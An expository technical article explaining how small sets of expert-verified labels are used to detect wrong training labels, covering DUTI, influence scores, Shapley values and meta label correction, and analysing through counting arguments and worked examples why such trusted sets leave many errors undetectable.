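# What a small set of trusted labels cannot reveal about errors in training labels

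## How a few trusted labels are used to find wrong training labels

In supervised machine learning, each item in a training set pairs an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, with a label, such as "repaid" or "cat". A training procedure (the learner) uses the whole set to produce a model that predicts labels for new inputs. The people or models that label a large training set (the main annotators) make mistakes, and a model trained on those mistakes tends to repeat them. Rechecking every label usually costs too much, but having experts verify a few dozen is affordable. Several methods use this small verified collection (the trusted set) to decide which of the remaining labels to recheck.

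A trusted set of this size cannot train a good model by itself, so the methods use it as a test. They search for the training labels that would have to change, or the training items that would have to be given less weight, for a retrained model to agree with the trusted labels. In the simplest case, the result is a list of probably mislabelled items for a person to check. How useful the list is, and what an item's absence from it means, depend on how the method chooses which items to flag.

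### Scattered errors and systematic errors

Some label errors are random slips by annotators, unrelated to the input. Others are systematic and follow a pattern in the inputs, as when annotators reject every applicant from one district regardless of merit. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes errors that occur completely at random, errors whose frequency depends only on an item's class, and errors that also depend on its features. Random slips belong to the first group and are probably easy to fix. Inputs that people find hard to classify produce errors of the third kind, which look harder to fix. Systematic errors also do more damage. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), robust models tolerate uniform noise well, but errors that push labels from one class towards another can reduce test accuracy by up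 to about 20% when 20% of labels are wrong.

Systematic errors are hard to see because the wrong labels agree with one another, which makes the data look consistent. Suppose a training set holds a hundred very similar inputs that should all be labeled "yes". If five are labeled "no" by accident, a model will predict "yes" for the whole group, and the five errors will stand out because the model fits them badly. If ninety-five are labeled "no", the model will predict "no" and fit the wrong labels well, so the five correct labels will stand out instead.

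Methods that use only the training set therefore work best on scattered errors. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They ranked the emails by self-influence, which estimates how much worse the model would do on an item if that item were removed from the training set. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a mislabelled outlier pulls the model towards its own label, while a clean item has low self-influence because the rest of the data support its label. A systematic error is also supported by the items around it, so distinguishing it from a correct label requires information from outside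 the training labels, which a trusted item can supply.

### DUTI: the smallest relabelling that satisfies the trusted items

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, turned this idea into an algorithm, DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items). It takes three inputs:

- the training set, $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ whose labels may be wrong;
- the trusted set, $m$ pairs $(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$, each with a number $c_j \ge 0$ for the expert's confidence in it, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$ and the items need not be a random sample;
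- the learner, because the algorithm has to work out which model any proposed relabelling would produce.

The learner must minimise an average loss plus a regularisation term, and this objective must be strongly convex and twice differentiable. Each set of training labels then gives exactly one model, which changes smoothly as the labels change.

Conceptually, DUTI searches for labels $Y'$ for the training inputs that are as close as possible to the original labels $Y$ while meeting two conditions. A model trained on $Y'$ must predict the correct label of every trusted item, and it must also predict $Y'$ on the training inputs. The second condition, self-consistency, rules out repairs that the retrained model would not reproduce, such as flipping one item's label while leaving the labels of many similar items unchanged. DUTI flags the items whose labels differ between $Y$ and $Y'$.

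Nobody can run that search directly. A thousand items with two possible labels allow $2^{1000}$ labellings, and testing each one means training a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore let labels move by continuous amounts and turn the strict conditions into costs. For regression, where labels are numbers, write $y'_i$ for the corrected label of item $i$, $\delta_i = y'_i - y_i$ for the size of the change, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. DUTI then looks for the changes that make a sum of three terms as small as possible:

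$$\min_{\delta}\;\; E_{\text{trusted}}\;+\;E_{\text{train}}\;+\;\gamma\,C$$

with

$$E_{\text{trusted}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} c_j\,\ell(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j;\theta),\qquad E_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(x_i,y'_i;\theta),\qquad C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|\delta_i|$$

Here $\ell$ is the learner's own loss, and $\theta$ must be the model that the learner produces from the corrected labels. The first term measures how badly the retrained model fits the trusted items, weighted by confidence. The second does the same for the corrected training labels, as a proxy for self-consistency. The third penalizes every change to a label, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. Because the third term sums absolute values, it favours leaving most labels exactly as they were over changing all of them slightly.

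The solution balances the three terms, so a trusted item can remain misfitted if fitting it would take too many changes. Zhang and colleagues set every $c_j$ to 100 in their experiments, which gives the trusted items a heavy weight.

The remaining optimisation problem contains a second one, the training of the model. Because the training objective is strongly convex, its gradient equals zero only at the trained model, so that equation can replace the inner problem. The implicit function theorem then gives $\partial\theta/\partial\delta$, the rate at which the trained parameters change as each label changes, and the algorithm can use it to improve the labels by gradient descent. With kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, the whole problem becomes convex and has a single solution.

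In classification, a label cannot move a fraction of the way from "cat" to "dog", so DUTI gives each item a probability distribution over the possible classes and penalizes moving probability away from the original label. It flags an item when most of the probability ends up on a different class.

DUTI ranks items by gradually lowering $\gamma$, the penalty for changing labels. It finds the largest $\gamma$ at which any label would change, then repeatedly halves $\gamma$ and solves the problem, starting each round from the previous solution. Every item whose label changes in some round is added to a list, and the process stops once the list has more items than the expert is willing to inspect. Items added earlier rank higher, and ties go to the item with the larger change. Each changed label's new value also serves as a proposed correction.

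### The hiring example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with invented hiring records from the world of Harry Potter. Each point is a former student with two features scored from 0 to 1: magical heritage (from a non-magical family to an old magical one) and education (from failing school to excelling). The label records whether the Ministry of Magic hired the student. Under a fair rule, the Ministry would hire everyone with education above 0.5, regardless of heritage. But the historical labels mark well-educated students from non-magical families as "not hired". Kernel logistic regression, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, reproduces this bias when trained on these labels.

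The trusted set consists of two more students, whose verified labels follow the fair rule. Training on those two alone would not recover the fair rule, because two points do not determine the slope of the boundary. DUTI instead uses them to correct the old records. It can most easily fit both students and keep the labels self-consistent by changing the rejections in the biased corner, and when allowed to flag twelve labels, it picks out true errors there.

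Three alternatives did worse than DUTI on the same records. Two of them flagged some correctly rejected students below the fair boundary: a first-order influence score, and a method that flagged any item whose label differed from that of the nearest trusted item. The third, a consistency check, wrongly flagged one label even though it was given the true number of errors in each class. Over 100 random redraws of the training data, with the two trusted students held fixed, DUTI had the best average trade-off between precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that are flagged).

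The tests on real data used more trusted items, relative to the number of training items, than the example with two trusted points. For German loan applications, where earlier work suggested a bias against applicants of 25 and under, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as the truth. By that standard, 96 of 340 training labels were wrong. The 40 trusted labels came from the same classifier, so they were correct by construction. For handwritten digits, they imitated an annotator with poor eyesight by having a neural network label blurred images, which made 133 of 400 labels wrong. With 160 trusted digits, DUTI proposed the right correction for more than half of the wrong labels in fewer than 200 attempts. It outperformed the alternatives on both datasets, but it had one trusted item for every eight or nine training items in the loan test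 and two for every five in the digit test.

### Influence scores and Shapley values

DUTI keeps retraining the model as the labels change. An influence score avoids this by asking, for a model that has already finished training, how its loss on the trusted set would respond to a very small change in the weight of one training item. Koh and Liang's formula, applied to the average trusted loss $L_{\text{trusted}}$, is

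$$I(z_i) \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{trusted}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained model and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It is easiest to read from the right. The last factor gives the direction in which item $z_i$ pulls the parameters. The inverse of $H$ converts that pull into actual movement, given the resistance of all the other items. The first factor translates the movement into a change in trusted loss. A positive score means that more weight on the item would make the model worse on the trusted set, which makes its label suspect.

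The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks do not meet this assumption, but Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects for a small network that had not finished training. They stress that the score describes local changes and leave open what happens when a group of items changes at once.

Influence scores are closely related to DUTI. An influence score can measure the effect of changing an item's label instead of its weight, and Zhang and colleagues show that this version is the first term in the gradient of DUTI's objective. At the original labels, it gives the direction in which the trusted items alone would push DUTI's first step. The full algorithm adds a penalty for changing labels and a self-consistency requirement, and it recomputes everything as the labels change. This matters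 when many wrong labels reinforce one another, because changing only one of them may barely affect the model.

The score that needs less computation can still catch a one-sided error. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested this on images of handwritten fours and nines, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. Each training item's score was its average influence over the test images that the model got wrong. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. In a second test, on chest X-rays, 20% of the positive diagnoses of fluid around the lungs were hidden. The flipped labels again tended to score higher, but the separation was weaker. Correctly labelled test images served as the trusted set in these tests. Four-fifths of the nines also kept their correct label, so the training data still contained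 evidence against the error.

The Shapley value takes a different route. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training items. Let $V(S)$ be the performance, measured on the trusted set, of a model trained only on the subset $S$ of the training data. The value of item $i$ is its average contribution:

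$$\phi_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \,\subseteq\, D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the training set $D$ without item $i$, and the binomial factor gives each subset size equal total weight. For example, suppose a training set has two items, a correct one (A) and a mislabelled one (B), and accuracy is 0.5 with no data, 0.9 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.7 with both. Adding A raises accuracy by 0.4 whether or not B is present, so A's value is 0.4. Adding B lowers accuracy by 0.2 in both cases, so B's value is −0.2, and a person checking the lowest values first would start with B.

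The number of subsets doubles with each extra item, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the value by sampling. They put the items in random order, add them one at a time, record each gain or loss, and stop early once further items make little difference. In three datasets with planted errors, the mislabelled items were among those with the lowest values. The simpler method of removing one item at a time and retraining did little better than random inspection for two of the three models.

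Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, worked out when to expect such success. If swapping a bad item for a clean one never lowers $V$, whatever else is in the training set, then picking the items with the highest Shapley values gives the best training subset of that size. Without some restriction on $V$, Shapley values can be no better than random guessing for deciding which of two subsets is more useful. The swapping condition is plausible for scattered errors, but it concerns only performance on the trusted set, so it does not cover mistakes that leave this performance unchanged.

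### From thousands of items to large models

The 2018 version of DUTI could handle only training sets in the thousands, since each optimisation step requires retraining the learner. Meta label correction applies the same two-level search to neural networks. A small auxiliary model proposes a corrected label for each noisy item, the main model trains on these labels, and the main model's loss on the clean set is used to update the auxiliary model. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, tested this on 50,000 small photographs, 2% of them with clean labels. With 40% of the remaining labels replaced at random, the original method reached 86.1% test accuracy and their faster variant 89.6%, in less than half the training time. A naive speed-up reached only 67.6%, because the main model overfitted the small clean set. Unlike DUTI,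 these systems apply their corrections during training without showing them to anyone.

A related approach leaves the labels alone and learns a weight for each item. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the update to the weight of item $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$u_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i,\tilde x_j)\,\tilde u_j$$

where $u_i$ and $\tilde u_j$ are the model's current errors on the training item and on trusted item $j$, and $K$ measures how similar the network finds the two inputs. Early in training, an item gains weight if its label matches those of similar trusted items and loses weight if it does not. Once the model fits the trusted items, their errors approach zero and the signal fades with them, after which wrong labels can regain some weight. The proof that wrong labels lose their weight in the first place assumes that the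 network finds items of the same class similar and items of different classes dissimilar.

These techniques are no longer limited to small models by the computing they require. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists a two-level method that reweights whole domains of training data for models with over 20 billion parameters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, run several influence-type methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. The techniques have also become more accurate. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that the older approximations often match actual retraining poorly. A newer method, MAGIC, differentiates through the entire training run and almost perfectly predicts the effect of removing data. It needs a separate pass for each quantity of interest, and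 each pass takes an amount of computing comparable to training. But the average loss on a trusted set is a single quantity, so one pass can score every training item against it.

### What the scores depend on

Computing these scores more accurately doesn't change what they measure. All of them depend on the model's behaviour on the trusted items and on assumptions about the data. In DUTI, the trusted items enter through the first term of the objective. Without it, the other two terms can only smooth out labels that disagree with their surroundings. The trusted items enter an influence score through the gradient of the trusted loss, and a Shapley value through $V$. Ghorbani and Zou require that an item which never changes $V$ receive the value zero. A wrong label that has no effect on the model's behaviour on any trusted item therefore gets the same score as a redundant correct one.

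DUTI relies on assumptions to find errors among thousands of training labels from a handful of trusted items. It assumes that the smallest repair is the most likely one, and that when the model misfits a trusted item, wrong training labels are the cause. Zhang and colleagues give three cases in which the second assumption fails: the model is too simple for the true boundary, the trusted items lie where there is little training data, or the model has overfitted noisy outcomes. In each case, DUTI flags training labels even though every one is correct.

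The choice of trusted items also determines which errors can be found. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, recommend choosing trusted items to suit the bias one hopes to find, for example concise answers if annotators may have favoured long ones. In the hiring records, a trusted set of two correctly labelled students from old magical families would not have exposed any wrong labels.

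## Why different training labels can fit the trusted items equally well

There are usually a vast number of ways to relabel the training data so that a retrained model agrees with the trusted items, and they change different labels. Counting these relabellings shows how little of a method's answer can come from the trusted labels alone.

### Counting the labellings

Suppose that every label is "yes" or "no" and that the learner is deterministic, so the same training labels always give the same model. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ training items, and $2^m$ possible patterns of predictions on $m$ trusted inputs. If we group the labellings by the predictions their models make on the trusted inputs, there are at most $2^m$ groups. The check cannot tell apart labellings in the same group.

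With 1,000 training items and 50 trusted items, about $10^{301}$ labellings fall into about $10^{15}$ bins. The average bin holds at least $2^{950}$ (roughly $10^{286}$) labellings. The bin that matches all 50 trusted labels may be larger or smaller than average.

A similar count applies to any deterministic method. For a fixed training set, fifty binary trusted labels can take at most $2^{50}$ combinations, so the method can produce at most $2^{50}$ different lists of suspects. If exactly 50 of the 1,000 training labels are wrong, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{84}$ possible sets of errors. If all of these were equally likely, the method's chance of naming the right set would be at most about 1 in $10^{70}$. The same reasoning gives the "counting bound" in *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of ways to find a few defective items by testing many at once. Identifying the fifty errors with certainty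 would take at least 283 yes-or-no answers, even with ideally chosen questions.

Most classifiers also output probabilities, so two labellings in the same bin can give different losses on the trusted set. But a lower loss only means the model assigns higher probabilities to the trusted labels. If a group of similar items has a mix of correct labels, marking them all "yes" would make the model assign a higher probability to a trusted "yes" in that group than training on the correct labels would.

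### The same gap in regression

When labels are numbers, linear algebra replaces the counting. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, write the prediction of a least-squares model as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Stacking the weights for $m$ trusted inputs gives a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, so that

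$$\text{predictions at the trusted inputs} = A\,y$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels. Kernel ridge regression, which Zhang and colleagues use with DUTI, has the same form. There, $A = \tilde K (K + n\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $K$ holds the similarities between training inputs, $\tilde K$ holds those between trusted and training inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation.

If a change $\delta$ to the training labels satisfies $A\delta = 0$, it leaves every trusted prediction unchanged. Since $A$ has $m$ rows, these changes form a space of at least $n - m$ dimensions. With 1,000 training items and 50 trusted items, that is at least 950 dimensions. For example, if a model always predicts the average of its training labels, raising one label by 5 and lowering another by 5 has no effect on any prediction, and neither does any other set of changes that sums to zero.

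Some of these invisible changes do not affect the model at all. In ordinary least squares with 1,000 training labels and 200 features, none of them redundant, the model has 200 parameters, so 800 dimensions of label changes leave it unchanged. Another 150 dimensions change the model but not its predictions at the fifty trusted inputs. Label errors in those 150 dimensions can make predictions worse on other inputs, and the trusted set cannot reveal them.

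Collecting more training data with the same kind of noise does not solve the problem. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) considers noisy labels with no trusted set, under the simplifying assumption that errors depend only on an item's true class. Even then, more than one combination of class distributions and error rates fits the noisy data. Mixing a little of one class's distribution into the other's and adjusting the assumed error rates to compensate gives exactly the same observed data.

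### How a method chooses among the candidates

DUTI can still return a single answer because it also penalizes changed labels and favours labels that the learner reproduces after training on them. Even when this objective has only one minimum, a different penalty could favour another labelling that fits the trusted items equally well. DUTI's decision to flag a label therefore depends partly on evidence from the trusted items and partly on the assumption that errors are few and correct labels follow a pattern the learner can reproduce.

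An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much these assumptions can help when they are true. They drew 100 noisy points from a sine curve and turned its second peak upside down, which made 24 labels wrong. They placed three trusted items near one side of that peak. The labels could change in at least 97 dimensions without affecting the fit to these items, yet DUTI flagged wrong labels across the whole peak, and its proposed corrections followed the sine curve closely. An influence score and a nearest-neighbour rule flagged only points near the trusted items and missed half the errors. Zhang and colleagues think DUTI found the others because its self-consistency term smoothed the corrections. If the far side of the dip had been real and only the labels near the trusted items had been wrong, DUTI would have received the same inputs and flagged the same points, including many with correct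 labels.

The preference for small repairs also has a drawback, because it favors changing the most influential labels, which are not necessarily the least reliable ones. Suppose the model gets one trusted item wrong. If we ignore self-consistency, the smallest repair changes the labels with the largest weights in that item's row of $A$, because they move the prediction furthest.

Small repairs are also easy to find. Meyer and colleagues calculated the share of test predictions that could flip if 1% of the training labels were wrong in the most damaging places. It was 49.3% for income data, 38.7% for mortgage decisions and 15.6% for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. These figures measure only how sensitive the predictions are to wrong labels, and the study had not found any in the data.

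Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) searched for such repairs in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. Their algorithm estimates how far relabelling each training item would move a chosen prediction, then adds items to the repair, most influential first, until it estimates that the prediction will flip. For many predictions, the repair covered less than 2% of the training set. When they relabelled those items and retrained, the prediction flipped for 86–87% of test items in a hate-speech dataset and about 40% in a set of graded essays. The algorithm works the same way whether the original prediction was right or wrong, so finding a small repair is weak evidence that the labels it changes were wrong.

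A label's presence in the repair is still some evidence that it is wrong. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the qualified tag-X applicants as defaulters. For tag-X applicants whom the resulting model misclassified, 60% of the labels in the repair were planted errors and 40% were not. For misclassified tag-Y applicants, only 23% were planted errors.

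Several repairs can also be equally small. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) describes Rain, a system that starts from a user's complaint about a result computed from a model's predictions, for example that a count should be 2 and not 1. Changing any one of several predictions would fix the count, but only one of those changes is correct. One version of Rain has a solver pick a smallest fix and then looks for the training items responsible. Which fix it gets depends on how the solver was written, and in some settings the true errors provably end up arbitrarily low in its ranking of training items. Another version spreads the complaint over all the predictions according to their probabilities instead of choosing one fix. Both were tested on matching publication records, with half of the "match" labels flipped and a complaint that was exactly right. The version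 that chose a single fix scored 0.71 for recall and the other scored 0.99, where 1 is best.

Self-consistency is misleading when the errors are consistent with one another. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found frequent errors that went in the same direction throughout the dataset because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels. A search for a labelling that such a model can reproduce would tend to leave those labels unchanged.

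### A worked example with ten groups

Suppose that 1,000 training items fall into ten groups of 100 nearly identical inputs, and that every correct label is "yes". The annotators marked 95 items "no" in each of groups 5 and 10, and labelled the other eight groups correctly. The 50 trusted items, all correctly labelled "yes", are in groups 1 to 5, with ten in each.

The first learner treats each group separately and predicts "yes" when more than half of the group's labels are "yes". A labelling passes the trusted check if "yes" has a majority in each of the first five groups, and about one in 48 of all $2^{1000}$ labellings passes. The ten trusted items in each group all test the same prediction, so fifty trusted items rule out no more labellings than five would, one from each group.

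The model fails the check in group 5. Changing any 46 of the 95 wrong labels there would be enough to give "yes" a majority, and there are about $3 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose them. Strict self-consistency requires every label in a group to match the group's prediction. Groups 1 to 5 must then be all "yes", while each of the other five can be all "yes" or all "no", which leaves 32 labellings. The one closest to the original labels corrects all 95 wrong labels in group 5, but in group 10 it changes the five correct labels to "no", because that takes fewer changes than correcting the other 95.

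An expert who checks the 100 flagged items will find that 95 are mislabeled. The other 95 wrong labels remain in the training set, even though this result looks excellent.

Now suppose a learner shares parameters across groups and cannot tell group 5 from group 10, perhaps because it sees only the district, which is the same for both. It pools their 200 labels, of which only 10 are "yes", and predicts "no" for both groups. The trusted items in group 5 require "yes", so self-consistency changes all 190 "no" labels to "yes". The trusted items in group 5 have therefore exposed the errors in group 10, which has no trusted items.

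This success depends on the two groups really having the same correct label. Suppose instead that "no" is correct for group 10. The training labels and trusted items stay the same, so each learner leads to the same flags as before:

| Learner | Correct label in group 10 | Items flagged | Flagged and truly wrong | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate groups | yes | 100 | 95 | 95 |
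| Separate groups | no | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Groups 5 and 10 pooled | yes | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Groups 5 and 10 pooled | no | 190 | 95 | 5 |

Each learner gives a perfect result in one case and a poor one in the other. The data cannot show which case applies, but a single trusted item in group 10 could.

### Errors too sparse to change a prediction

Wrong labels can also go unnoticed in groups that do have trusted items. With the separate-groups learner, 49 of the 100 labels in group 1 could be wrong and the model would still predict "yes" for the whole group. If 49 labels were wrong in each of the five groups with trusted items, and every label in the other five groups were wrong, the model would still predict all fifty trusted labels correctly, even though 745 of the 1,000 training labels would be wrong.

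Real learners are less extreme, but they also tolerate many errors. In the test on publication records, flipping 30% of the "match" labels, or about 7% of all training labels, did little harm. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* explains that the model treated these errors as outliers instead of fitting them. Its performance fell sharply only once more than half of the "match" labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in accuracy when they relabelled up to 30% of a training set.

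A check based on the loss on trusted items uses more information than one that only counts mistakes. A few wrong training labels might lower the predicted probability of a trusted "yes" from 0.99 to 0.95, which slightly raises the loss but leaves the predicted label unchanged. Methods that need no trusted set can also help. One is ranking items by training loss, which worked better on the publication records when there were few errors than when there were many.

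### Correct trusted items that reveal nothing

Zhang and colleagues point out that their hiring example would have failed with a different pair of trusted students. Suppose both students came from old magical families, one with the best education and labelled "hired", the other with the worst and labelled "not hired". Both labels are correct under the fair rule, but the biased model also predicts them, because the wrong rejections are all of students from non-magical families.

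The original records therefore satisfy both trusted items without DUTI having to correct the rejections in the biased corner. Verifying a hundred more students from old magical families would not help. In the version that worked, the fair rule and the biased model disagreed about the trusted students. Choosing such students deliberately requires some idea of where the bias lies. Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2020), in *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*, found a similar result in one idealised linear setting, where trusted items improved the guarantees only if they lay in the same directions as the errors.

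### Misfits without any wrong labels

DUTI's false alarms have a different cause in each of the three cases that Zhang and colleagues illustrate.

In one case, the model is too simple. The true boundary between the classes is curved, but the learner can draw only straight lines, so it gets both trusted items wrong. DUTI can improve the fit by relabelling training items until a straight line suits them better. The pooled learner in the ten-group example is also too simple when groups 5 and 10 have different correct labels.

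In another case, the trusted items lie where there is little training data. The learner has to extend its boundary there, and many extensions fit the training data equally well. If it picks one that fits the trusted items poorly, the cause is missing data, but DUTI can only change the labels of existing training items. This may happen when experts verify recent cases and the training set is old.

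In the last case, the learner overfits. Near the true boundary, the outcome may be close to random, so neighbouring items correctly have different labels. A learner that is too flexible bends its boundary to fit these chance outcomes, which puts some trusted items on the wrong side and leads DUTI to flag ordinary variation as error.

Zhang and colleagues say that DUTI should not be used in any of these cases. But an expert may not recognise them in advance, because the visible symptom is the same as for a real label error. If the expert checks the flagged items and finds them all correct, Zhang and colleagues advise looking for one of these other causes, but by then the expert has already done the work of checking. The diagnosis is harder when real errors and a poorly chosen model occur together, since some of the flags will be right.

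### Planted errors in handwritten digits and chest X-rays

The influence-function tests by Jørgensen and colleagues show what a trusted set can do under more favourable conditions. In the digit test, they flipped the labels of about 1,190 of the 5,949 nines, left all 5,842 fours unchanged, and trained a network with three convolutional layers on the altered data. To make the influence formula feasible to compute, they kept only the diagonal of its matrix of second derivatives, which ignores interactions between parameters.

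At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rates Jørgensen and colleagues reported imply that roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones were flagged, so about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong. They knew which labels they had flipped when they compared thresholds, but a user with unknown errors would have to choose a threshold without that information.

Two design choices made the errors easier to see. Jørgensen and colleagues tried several networks and selected the one that the flipped labels harmed most clearly, because they wanted errors with a measurable effect. They also scored training images only against misclassified test images. A wrong label that contributed to none of those mistakes was unlikely to score high, even if it made the model less confident about images it still classified correctly. With the separate-groups learner above, the only misclassified trusted items would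 be those in group 5, and the errors in group 10 would not influence them.

ResNet18, the network used for the chest X-rays, has about 11 million parameters, so Jørgensen and colleagues computed the second derivatives only for its last layer. They examined one misclassified X-ray in detail and found that three of the ten training images that most harmed its prediction had flipped labels, compared with all ten for a misclassified nine in the digit test. Fewer than a fifth of all the training labels were flipped, so three in ten is more than expected by chance, but it comes from a single X-ray. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the result may be weaker because they used only the last layer, or because the network had not fully learned to classify the X-rays.

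They also give an example of high scores without planted errors. A network trained on digits with their original labels mistook a four for a two. Six of the ten most influential training images had pushed it towards that mistake. All six were labelled "2" and had high scores because they looked similar to the misread four. Nothing suggests that their labels were wrong.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a comparable ambiguity in language models. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any of the sentences that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. This showed whether the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence scores picked out the same sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain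 the property itself.

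## Errors in regions the trusted items do not sample

In the ten-group example, the trusted labels in group 5 determined either every label in group 10 or none of them, depending on the learner. Most learners fall between these extremes. A trusted label gives strong evidence about the labels of training items that the learner treats as similar to the trusted item, and weak evidence about the rest. Where the trusted labels give almost no evidence, wrong labels can stay in the training set however carefully experts verified the trusted ones.

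### How evidence spreads from a trusted item

Consider a learner that trains by gradient descent on squared error. One small step on training item $i$ changes its prediction at a trusted input $\tilde x$ by

$$\Delta f(\tilde x) \;=\; \eta\, K(\tilde x, x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the bracket is the model's current error on item $i$, and $K$ measures how similar the learner finds the two inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version for networks that output class probabilities, and it contains the same similarity factor. Correcting the label $y_i$ by an amount $\delta$ would change the effect of this step by $\eta K(\tilde x, x_i)\,\delta$. If $K$ is close to zero, the correction makes almost no difference at the trusted input, so the trusted label is almost no evidence about whether $y_i$ is right.

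The learners that Zhang and colleagues used with DUTI measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

$$K(\tilde x, x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity to the trusted input falls with distance. Similarity is 1 at the trusted input itself, about 0.61 at one length-scale away, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. In a single training step, it would take about 90 labels at three length-scales to move the trusted prediction as far as one label right beside the trusted input. Small differences also add up across features, so two inputs that differ by half a length-scale in each of 36 features are three length-scales apart.

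With a longer length-scale, a trusted label counts as evidence about more distant inputs, but the learner also smooths over real differences between inputs. Zhang and colleagues chose their learners' settings by cross-validation on the original training labels, so the distance over which a trusted label counted as evidence depended partly on labels that might be wrong.

In a neural network, the similarity of two inputs comes from the model's parameters $w$:

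$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_w f(x),\, \nabla_w f(x')\rangle$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this quantity, the empirical neural tangent kernel, as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a very small parameter update. If only the last layer is trained, it reduces to the overlap between the two inputs' features from the earlier layers. Two photographs with almost no pixels in common can share many of these features, so a trusted label on one image can be evidence about others that are far from it under a Gaussian kernel on pixels.

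It is harder to predict which images those will be. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) found the 25 nearest neighbours of each of a set of photographs of common objects in various settings, using the feature spaces of several networks. The neighbours showed the same kind of object far more often than the same setting. Suppose annotators had mislabelled animals photographed in snow. A trusted photograph of a frog in snow would then be more informative about frogs on grass, whose labels are correct, than about birds in snow. Neighbours can also belong to another class. When Singla and colleagues searched for web images similar to a photograph of a king snake, ignoring the images' own labels, some results contained no king snake. They were collecting new training images, but a method that passes labels between similar images would face the same problem.

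The similarities can also change as a network adapts during training, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes, although earlier work on fine-tuning language models found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that the kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but mostly keeps its direction. Developers could therefore estimate before fine-tuning which training items a trusted item will bear on. But the resulting table of similarities might not correspond to any topic or subgroup they could name.

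### How DUTI found errors far from the trusted items

Corrections can extend beyond items that directly resemble the trusted ones. In the sine-curve experiment, the curve was $\sin(2\pi x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and the peak between 1 and 1.5 was flipped. Zhang and colleagues placed three trusted items near one side of this peak and deliberately left the rest of it without any. These three were enough for DUTI to flag wrong labels across the whole peak, while the influence score and the nearest-neighbour rule missed half the errors. Each method flagged 25 labels. Over 100 repetitions with fresh training data, DUTI clearly had the best average trade-off between precision and recall.

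The smoothing that Zhang and colleagues credit to the self-consistency term comes from the learner, kernel ridge regression, which reproduces smooth patterns well and jagged ones badly. In terms of the kernel matrix $K$ of the training inputs, any set of labels is a sum of patterns (the eigenvectors of $K$), and after training the model leaves a fraction

$$\frac{n\lambda}{\mu + n\lambda}$$

of each pattern unfitted, where $\mu$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. With a Gaussian kernel, smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the model fits them almost completely.

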